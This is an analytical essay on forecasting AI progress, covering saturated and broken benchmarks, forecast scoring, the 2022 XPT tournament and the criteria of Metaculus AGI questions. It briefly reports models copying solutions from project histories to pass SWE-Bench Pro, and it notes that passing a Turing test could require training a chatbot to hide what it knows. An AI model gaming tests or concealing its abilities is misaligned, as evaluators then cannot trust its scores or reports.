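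Forecasters can also overlook a maximum score that they could calculate from the question. RE-Bench, the machine learning benchmark in the 2025 survey, is not capped at 100%, but the survey listed an estimated maximum for each of its seven tasks. These maximums average 1.82, and according to Epoch AI, some people forecast a higher score.

### Predicting the last few points on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a system has to work out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every task has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for them individually, and the test taker gets two attempts at each answer.

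Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the benchmark's public tasks, about 15 points above the previous best (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% (Manifold, *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*).

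In late October 2026, the Metaculus community's median forecast for the best score before 2027 was 96.5%, with half of the probability between 94.4% and 98.3%. A system at the bottom of that range gets about one answer in 18 wrong, and one at the top about one in 59, so the 755 forecasters agree less closely than they seem to. In log-odds, the range is about as wide as one from 40% to 70%.

Scoring the forecast won't show much either. A forecaster who put all their probability on 96.5% would have a CRPS of about 0.02 if the result landed at either end of that range. This is better than either forecaster's score in the earlier example, where the benchmark result was 70%, but only because the range of plausible results is so narrow here.

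The remaining points may not measure reasoning alone. People average only about 50% on these puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that some are ambiguous, sometimes by design. If two rules fit the examples, a system can use its two attempts to submit both answers. An AI system could therefore approach 100% partly by being better than people at guessing which answers the puzzle designers intended.

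The official record can also lag behind what AI can do. As *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the private questions. When the record is around 95%, one missing result could determine how a forecasting question about the last few points resolves.

### Tests that change while a question is open

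When maintainers correct a flawed benchmark, forecasters may not be able to compare new scores with old ones. OSWorld, for example, changes continuously. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI notes that its maintainers have revised 10% of the task instructions since a large update in July 2025, and that another 10% of tasks use live data from the web. A system's score could rise or fall because a website changed.

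The recorded OSWorld result for the end of 2025 also changed, from 66.3% to 72.6%, after Epoch AI published its analysis of the survey. The benchmark has 361 tasks, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The correction of 6.3 points was more than twice that.

Changing the software around a model can raise scores too. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its tools, testing environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested important models. The same models scored significantly higher. If a forecasting question about the record score had used Epoch AI as its source, the upgrade alone could have pushed the score over the question's threshold.

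### What a high score leaves out

A system that scores near 100% usually gets the tasks right, but it may still not be reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

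| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when consistency is required.

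Much of the widening occurs because small error rates compound over 16 answers. If errors occurred at random, a system that is right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 right 70% of the time, and one that is right 91.2% of the time would do so 23% of the time. The actual figures are higher because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. On average, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

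The results don't show how often AI fails at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. The results also don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the top models did on a single try, and nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

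Question writers can get more information from a nearly saturated benchmark by requiring consistency. On this exam, the record single-try score is about two points below the maximum, while the record consistent score is nearly eight points below it. Both measures use the same questions, so no one has to write a new test.

AI can also score highly on a benchmark with poor work. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of software projects to review AI repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs. They came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, but the finding suggests that a forecast that AI will score 90% on the benchmark is a poor guide to how much usable code it will write. Scale Labs gives a similar warning about Humanity's Last Exam. It describes a high score as evidence of expert knowledge on questions with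 definite answers, which would not by itself suggest that AI can do research on its own.

### Harder tests

The usual response to saturation is a harder test. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

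OpenAI found 200 broken tasks in an AI-assisted review, and the engineers it hired found 249. The best system scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so even by the lower count it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Flaws in a benchmark can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, so the number of broken tasks gives only a rough estimate of the highest achievable score.

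Scores on other replacement benchmarks have also risen quickly. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 100% in July 2026 on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2. The entry came from outside researchers, and the demonstration games are not the private test, so scores on the official benchmark may be much further below the maximum.

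Harder tests also tend to be smaller, because the tasks are expensive to write. FrontierMath's fourth tier has 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. Epoch AI (2026) reports that AI models had collectively solved 17 of the private problems by January 2026. Each private problem is worth about two percentage points, and the standard error of a score near 50% is about seven points, so luck on three or four problems could decide a forecasting question with a 50% threshold on this tier.

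### Combining many benchmarks

Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 because so many individual benchmarks were becoming saturated. The index combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. It estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, so it can compare models that took different tests. When the best systems saturate an easy benchmark, better results on harder ones can still raise their index scores.

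The AI 2026 survey asked about this index, whereas each benchmark question in its 2025 predecessor covered a single test. AI Futures Project and AI Digest collected answers until 25 January 2026. They also asked about "uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work.

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies the survey's question. In April 2026, its traders gave a 54% chance to a score between 170 and 180 and a 19% chance to a higher one, with a median of about 174. Ajeya Cotra had predicted 169 in January, when the record was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year. Her forecast almost exactly continued that trend for a year, while the traders expected scores to rise faster. This difference is clear on the index, but it could be hard to see on a benchmark where the top score is already 94%, because only a few points remain.

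The drawback is that few people know what an index score of 169 means. Planned Obsolescence translates it into a score of about 85% on FrontierMath's first three tiers, though Cotra expected the actual score to be nearer 80% because progress would slow as scores approached the maximum. A forecaster has to go back to the individual benchmarks to say what tasks a system with an index score of 174 could do.

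Epoch AI can also change the index by adding benchmarks or rescaling the scores. Under the Manifold rules, the latest official figure counts, but if the scores' meaning has changed, the person resolving the question may adjust them to be comparable with the old ones. Flaws in the component benchmarks also affect the index. If leading systems score near the maximum on most of the benchmarks, their positions on the index will depend on the few hard ones that remain.

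### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, since a task can always be longer, and its units are easy to understand. Log-odds gains near the top of a test are hard to picture, but most people can see why a system that completes 16-hour tasks is more useful than one that completes 4-hour tasks.

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half of the time, can also saturate in practice, even though it is reported in hours. To estimate it, METR needs tasks long enough for the system to fail often. If the system completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR can tell that the horizon is long, but not how long.

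Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 shows the difficulty. Planned Obsolescence notes that METR would need new tasks to measure even that accurately. For her 80th percentile, she could only say that the horizon would be too long for METR to determine, but perhaps about 40 hours in reality. (Cotra has since joined METR, as Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* discloses.)

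In February 2026, traders in a Manifold market gave a 72% chance that METR's time horizon would exceed 40 hours during the year, and the same chance that the market's creator would still consider the measure important at the end of the year. The first forecast depends on METR finding suitable tasks as well as on what AI can do.

The AI 2026 survey asked for the horizon's doubling time instead. Manifold has a market that copies this question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, and in March 2026 its traders gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be under four months. The horizon would become about 11 times as long in a year if it doubled every 3.5 months, and about six times as long if it doubled every 4.5 months.

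A doubling time depends less on any single measurement than a question about the record does, because it uses results from several models. But it is further from what people directly observe, because it comes from fitting a line to the leading models' horizons. A few badly measured horizons at the end could change the line's slope. If METR replaces its tasks with a clear successor of similar difficulty, the Manifold question will use the new tasks, so someone will have to judge whether they are similar enough.

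### Counting real achievements

Forecasters could ask what AI has accomplished instead of how it scores on tests. In January 2026, Epoch AI said it was developing a benchmark of open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. The answers could not have leaked because nobody knew them, and a correct solution would be useful in itself.

A count of such achievements is harder to interpret than a test score. The count depends on which problems people give to AI and how much they spend on them. Ten minor results may also matter less than one important theorem. It can be unclear whether an achievement counts at all, as with the mathematics paper in Planned Obsolescence's forecasts.

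Company revenue, which the AI 2026 survey also covered, has no maximum and is easier to count. But it can rise because of better marketing or lower prices even if the systems' abilities don't change.

### When a benchmark fills up

One reply to these complaints is that saturation is useful information. Akhtar and colleagues argue that scores near the ceiling of a sound benchmark may show that AI has mastered the task. The date when that happens then shows how fast AI has progressed. Someone who expected AI to take ten years to get from 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam learned that it was improving much faster than they had thought when it took less than two.

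There is a good argument for asking when a record score will pass a threshold, but the threshold should be well below the ceiling. Suppose the record follows a logistic curve and the odds of a correct answer triple every six months. The score rises by about 4.6 points a month at 50% but by only 0.9 points a month at 95%. If two testers' measurements differ by two points, their dates for passing 50% will be about two weeks apart, and their dates for passing 95% will be more than two months apart. If mistakes in the answer key put the ceiling at 94%, even a system that answers every question correctly will never pass 95%.

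Date questions can also reveal disagreements that don't show up in short-term forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, experts, superforecasters and the public nearly agreed on what the time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year. But their median forecasts for when it would reach eight hours were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

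## Whether results show who forecasts better

The AI questions that have resolved so far are weak evidence of whose forecasts to trust in future, because there are few of them and many measure nearly the same thing. Experts can look much better than superforecasters or no better at all, depending on which questions we count.

### The tournament of 2022

The main comparison of the two groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 172 questions covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another.

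Published accounts differ on how many of the tournament's participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. One summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a post the institute wrote with Bridget Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The post's figures are almost certainly right, because it also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey at the start.

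The institute used the term "expert" broadly. It recruited experts through university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, so these experts were probably more worried than their colleagues elsewhere. The 14 experts on biological risks included eight graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had put on four AI outcomes. Domain experts are people forecasting in their own field. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

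| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. They had a warning when the MATH record jumped to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, far above what the crowd in Jacob Steinhardt's contest had expected. XPT participants could still revise their forecasts until the end of October.

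### What counts as the outcome

A forecaster gives almost no probability to any exact benchmark score, such as 84.3%, so the first three rows of the table must refer to ranges of scores. Organisers can ask for the probability of each range, which *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* describes as the usual method. Or they can ask for percentiles and afterwards work out the probability of the range that contains the actual score.

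The choice of range can change the figure a great deal. Take the two forecasters from the earlier example, A, who expects a score of 55%, and B, who expects 75%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the result is 70%, these are the probabilities they gave to "the outcome":

| Range that counts as the outcome | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5% to 72.5% | 7% | 17% | 2.7 |
| 60% to 80% | 30% | 62% | 2.1 |
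| 65% or more | 16% | 84% | 5.3 |

A's forecast seems badly wrong in the first row and only mildly wrong in the second, although it is the same in both. B does better in every row, but the margin varies widely.

The institute's summary does not list the ranges it used, so we can't use the 7.2% for MMLU to judge how surprised the superforecasters were. Someone who spreads their probability equally over ten ranges will give 10% to the correct one. Comparing the groups is safer because the same range applies to both. The institute also reports that scores on all three benchmarks were well above what participants had expected.

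The Olympiad question avoids this difficulty because it asked for a date. The 2.3% and 8.6% are the chances the groups gave to AI winning gold as early as it did.

### How a lead on AI became a tie

Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The tournament could detect large differences, since a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

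The groups tied partly because the AI results were a small part of the total. If we treat each of the four outcomes above as a yes/no question that resolved Yes, the average Brier score is 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, a gap of 0.24. If the groups had scored equally on the other 34 questions, the gap across all 38 would have been 0.025.

The groups' scores differed on the other questions, and the superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

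The climate experts were also different people from the AI experts. The overall "expert" score combines AI specialists who did comparatively well with climate specialists who did comparatively badly, so it is a poor guide to either group's performance. With more AI questions and fewer climate questions, the same forecasts could have given the experts a clear win.

Metaculus defended its record on AI partly by arguing that its critics had relied on a small subset of its questions.

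Question choice also helps explain why individual participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

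Unlikely events favour the no-change rule. Suppose there are 20 unrelated questions about attacks with biological weapons, each with a true chance of 2%. There is a 67% chance that none of the attacks happens, and in that case the no-change rule beats a forecaster who gave exactly the right probability. The rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while the forecaster scores 0.0004 on each question.

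On AI questions, the no-change rule predicts that nobody will break a record. It was wrong about all four outcomes in the table, so its good overall score doesn't justify using it for benchmarks.

Combining people's forecasts helped much more than choosing the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. That improvement was over five times the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. Even so, the evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and the median did not beat the trend.

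### Four results that are nearly one

If we ask only whose probabilities to trust on AI, and start out undecided between the two groups, we can multiply the four ratios in the XPT table. The product is about 65, so the evidence would seem to favour the experts by 65 to 1.

That calculation assumes the four results are independent, but one unexpectedly good language model can raise the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and also help win an Olympiad medal. A forecaster who is wrong about how fast language models will improve is therefore likely to be wrong on all four.

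A standard formula gives the number of independent results that would carry as much evidence as *n* correlated ones. If every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* results is as variable as the average of

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, this is 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.7), or about 1.3. If we scale the evidence down in proportion, the odds in favour of the experts fall from 65 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

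The correlation of 0.7 is only a plausible guess, and at 0.3 the odds would be about 9 to 1. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never gives more than 1/*ρ* independent results, which is about 1.4 at a correlation of 0.7.

For the same reason, Steinhardt's contest adds less evidence than it might seem to. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he wrote that he had become somewhat more optimistic that experts can forecast accurately with some training and the right incentives. But his evidence comes from MATH and MMLU, two of the XPT's four outcomes.

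Tournaments on other subjects have the same problem. In 2024, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox by the end of the year. If the virus spread widely, many of the answers would be Yes, and if it was contained, most would be No. The 15 questions therefore gave more evidence about who forecasts better than one independent question would, but much less than 15 independent questions would.

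Metaculus proposed giving each question in a related group of *N* a weight of

log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

Three related questions then count as 1.5 and four count as about 1.9. These counts are higher than the 1.3 above because the formula depends only on the number of questions, not on how closely they are related. Metaculus accepts that the right weights are partly a matter of judgement.

The weights made a large difference in a contest of over 300 questions that Metaculus ran for forecasting bots that year. One bot that had answered more than 100 of them fell from 18th place to 36th when related questions counted for less. Another came 40th among the bots but first in a separate comparison with professional forecasters. It had given the song "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning an award that the song went on to win, and the professionals had not forecast that question. Even so, the bot's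 lead over the professionals could easily have been due to luck.

Metaculus concluded that such contests are far noisier than most people, including its own staff, would expect. The XPT has 38 resolved questions, fewer than that bot contest had, and some of them are closely related. A tie between groups on so few questions is weak evidence that they forecast equally well.

### The questions that resolve first

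A question about when something will happen resolves as soon as it happens, so if we look at the results too soon, we mostly see the events that came early.

Suppose forecasters give exactly the right probabilities for 100 such questions about unrelated events. Each event has a constant chance of happening over time, with a median wait of seven years. After three years, about 26 of the events will have happened, all before their median dates. Anyone who counts only resolved questions will conclude that the forecasters expected progress to be much too slow.

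Metaculus's early record on AI had this problem. By 2021, Metaculus had asked 41 date questions about AI, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven resolved earlier than the community had predicted, and five of those resolved so early that the community had given them no more than a 25% chance of resolving by then. Forecasters appear to have badly underestimated AI progress only if we leave out the questions that were still open.

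| Chance the community had given to resolution by then | Questions | Number expected to resolve | Number that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |

If the forecasts were right, at least five or six of the 11 questions in the last three rows should have resolved, but four did. If anything, the community expected too much. But the evidence is limited, and one of the open questions in the last row arguably should have resolved already.

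The result was similar for Metaculus's 41 resolved yes/no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a certain date, most of which lasted only a few months. The community's forecasts implied that 17 or 18 would resolve Yes, but 11 did. If the forecasts were accurate and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5%. But a general slowdown in AI would affect many of the questions, so they were probably correlated, which would make the true chance higher.

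The community's forecasts on the 16 resolved numeric questions had a different weakness. Eight answers indicated faster progress than expected and eight indicated slower, so the forecasts didn't lean either way. But 14 of the 16 answers fell outside the middle half of the community's distribution. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about eight would. If the questions were also independent, 14 or more would do so about once in 500 tries.

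Some of those misses had little to do with AI. On one question, a boom in bitcoin mining had raised the price of graphics chips. On others, scores stayed flat, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them. The only two answers that fell in the middle half were counts of research papers, which tend to follow a steady trend.

The XPT's 38 resolved questions include the Olympiad question because AI won gold early. Other date questions, such as when the first advanced AI will become publicly known, remain open. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's AI experts generally predicted somewhat nearer dates for AI milestones than other participants did. Each milestone that AI hasn't reached therefore slightly favours the superforecasters, but it won't count until the question resolves.

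A fairer method is to pick a date and score every question on the probability each group gave to the event happening by then. Suppose the Olympiad question was one of ten, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6% on each, and the other nine events had not happened. On the Olympiad question alone, the experts' Brier score is better by 0.12. Averaged over all ten, it is better by less than 0.01. If there were 20 questions and the other 19 events had not happened, the superforecasters would be very slightly ahead.

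### Eighteen months of fast progress

The most recent comparison of AI forecasters reached a firmer conclusion than the XPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared a year and a half of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

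Todd included his own forecasts, which he made when he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The record was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026, though part of that rise may have come from Epoch AI correcting faulty problems in June. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the record was already 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

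He gives two reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He had also thought of scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. These explanations are more useful than the scores alone because other forecasters can check whether they are making the same mistakes.

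Underestimates were easier to find because Todd scored the forecasts in October, and many of them were for the end of 2026. A benchmark record can prove a forecast too low by passing it before the deadline, but nothing can prove it too high until the year is over. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of the year may turn out to be too optimistic, but he couldn't yet know when he wrote. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic was already too low in July.

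This can't account for the FrontierMath result, because a record of 94% will not fall back to 32%. But forecasts whose deadlines had passed were more mixed. In the survey of predictions for 2025, Epoch AI judged the medians mostly good, though some were too high and others too low. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

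The experts' advantage over superforecasters also depends on the question. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. As with the Olympiad, an apparent early success gets attention, but a full account would include all the survey's other milestones.

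A few people instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI progress is extremely fast. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. The method of averaging mattered almost as much as the new data. In their first estimate, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

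All of these forecasts cover the same 18 months, in which AI improved quickly. If most of the results depend on the overall pace of AI progress, people who expect fast progress will rank near the top in any such period, whether they reason well or are just optimistic. On Metaculus's questions before 2021, cautious forecasters would have done better. Doing well in both periods would be stronger evidence of skill than doing very well in only the later one.

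### Accuracy and fears of catastrophe

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were much more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

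The short-term results have not shown who forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a strong link between forecasting accuracy and concern about AI. If accurate forecasters were nearly all unworried, or nearly all alarmed, the pattern would probably have shown up. But a weaker link could easily be hidden. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Luck in the accuracy scores widens this margin, because the measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability (the share of their variation that comes from skill). If the reliability is 0.3, the true correlation between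 skill and fear of catastrophe could be as large as 0.28 in either direction.

The accuracy scores also cover bioweapons, hydrogen prices and carbon capture, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with judgement about AI. The experts, who were more worried than the superforecasters, did better on the four AI outcomes. This does not necessarily make their fears more credible, because those outcomes are about how fast AI improves. A superforecaster could accept being wrong about the speed and still think that people will keep AI under control. In the 2023 debate, news that AI had reached major milestones in coding or mathematics would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate of the risk.

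Results are even weaker evidence of who forecasts better when forecasters agree about the near future. Participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about the risks, and the most and least worried forecasters gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. Questions that both groups answer similarly have little value of discrimination (VOD).

More resolved forecasts would help show who forecasts better. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the shortage of them among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They also observe that people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI.

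The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A Yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a No would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence about which group forecasts better.

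## When the criteria do not match the headline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed definition, so anyone who writes a forecasting question about AGI has to supply one. People will still be able to argue about whether AGI exists, whatever Nick Bostrom has said about it by 2030.

The choice of criterion can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median date by which AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people was 2047. When the survey asked about automating all occupations, the median was 69 years later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says this gap is hard to explain, since occupations are just bundles of tasks.

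A question's criteria can fail in two ways. If they are vague, two people who expect exactly the same AI systems could give 10% and 90% to "Will AI reach human level by 2030?" If they are precise but measure the wrong thing, everybody can agree on the answer and still disagree about whether the event in the headline has happened. The second failure is easier to miss because people who quote a forecast often repeat the title and the median date but leave out the criteria.

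### Four tests chosen in 2020

The best-known example is on Metaculus. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had about 1,800 forecasters by October 2026. They predict when somebody will have devised, tested and announced a single software system that can do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.
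2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

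The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what is happening in the game. The aim is to exclude a bundle of separate programs, one for each test.

This clause doesn't guarantee generality, as *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous* points out. Somebody could further train a model like GPT-5 on SAT problems, pronoun puzzles and the Atari game. A single network would then handle all three and could discuss its own answers, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks.

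Someone also has to decide whether a system has passed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, which shares its title with a stricter Metaculus question, can be settled by a demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The answer is the date when the system's abilities first became public, even if the decision comes later.

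Metaculus's administrators have had to interpret the first test in the weak question. They concluded that it must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges, because transcripts of past Loebner contests show judges asking Winograd questions.

### What a silver medal would show

That reading makes the Turing test much harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, written in 2023, argues that the test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which people search for the system's weak points. In the 2018 finals, each of four judges questioned each of four bots for 25 minutes, alongside a human. A bot had to fool at least half of the judges to win silver.

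Even a perfect imitation would often lose. If the judges could only guess, each would be wrong half of the time, and the bot would fool at least two of the four, enough to win, 69% of the time. A much worse bot that fooled each judge only 20% of the time would still win 18% of the time. One contest is therefore a poor measurement, and the word "reliably" in the criteria doesn't specify how many contests a system has to win.

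The test also penalizes some kinds of ability. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, notes that a bot wouldn't seem very human if it knew the exact population of Norway. A judge could also unmask many commercial chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon and watching for a polished refusal. For its chatbot to pass, a company would have to remove some safeguards and train the chatbot to hide what it knows. Neither change has much to do with making the system more general.

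### A date that has hardly moved

The table shows the community's median dates for the weak question and for the stricter question about "general" AI.

| When people made the forecasts | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The weak question's median fell quickly at first. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that one team in the XPT noted it had moved six years closer during 2022. At one point the median was as early as 18 October 2025. The stricter question's median has fallen further, from about 50 years away in 2020, but not steadily. 80,000 Hours reports that it rose by two years in the year to February 2026.

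Between October 2025 and October 2026, the weak question's median moved by only six weeks. In roughly the same period, the record on FrontierMath more than doubled, helped by corrections to the problems. Metaculus forecasters did become more optimistic about AI, but the change appeared mainly in the stricter question, whose median moved two and a half years closer.

### The slowest test sets the date

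A system has to pass all four tests, so the question resolves only when it passes the last one. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which a single system could first pass each test, and a system that can pass a test doesn't lose the ability, the date for the whole set is

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

The chance of passing all four tests by a given date can't be higher than the chance of passing the hardest one, and it is usually lower. If the chance of passing each test by that date is 1 in 2 and the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is 1 in 16.

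Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 99% chance of passing the Winograd schemas test by the end of 2027, 95% for the SAT, 70% for the Turing test and 60% for the Atari game. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is 40%. Raising the first two figures to 100% would increase it only to 42%, while raising the Atari figure to 90% would increase it to 59%. Progress in the abilities where AI is already strong therefore barely changes the forecast.

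Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) describes a February post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests in the "weakly general AI" question as passed: the Winograd schemas by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. Only the test on a 1984 Atari game remained. His count is generous, because it combines three models when the question requires one, and the administrators' reading of the Loebner test may be stricter than his. But if he is roughly right, a forecast on this question is now largely a forecast about AI performance on the Atari game.

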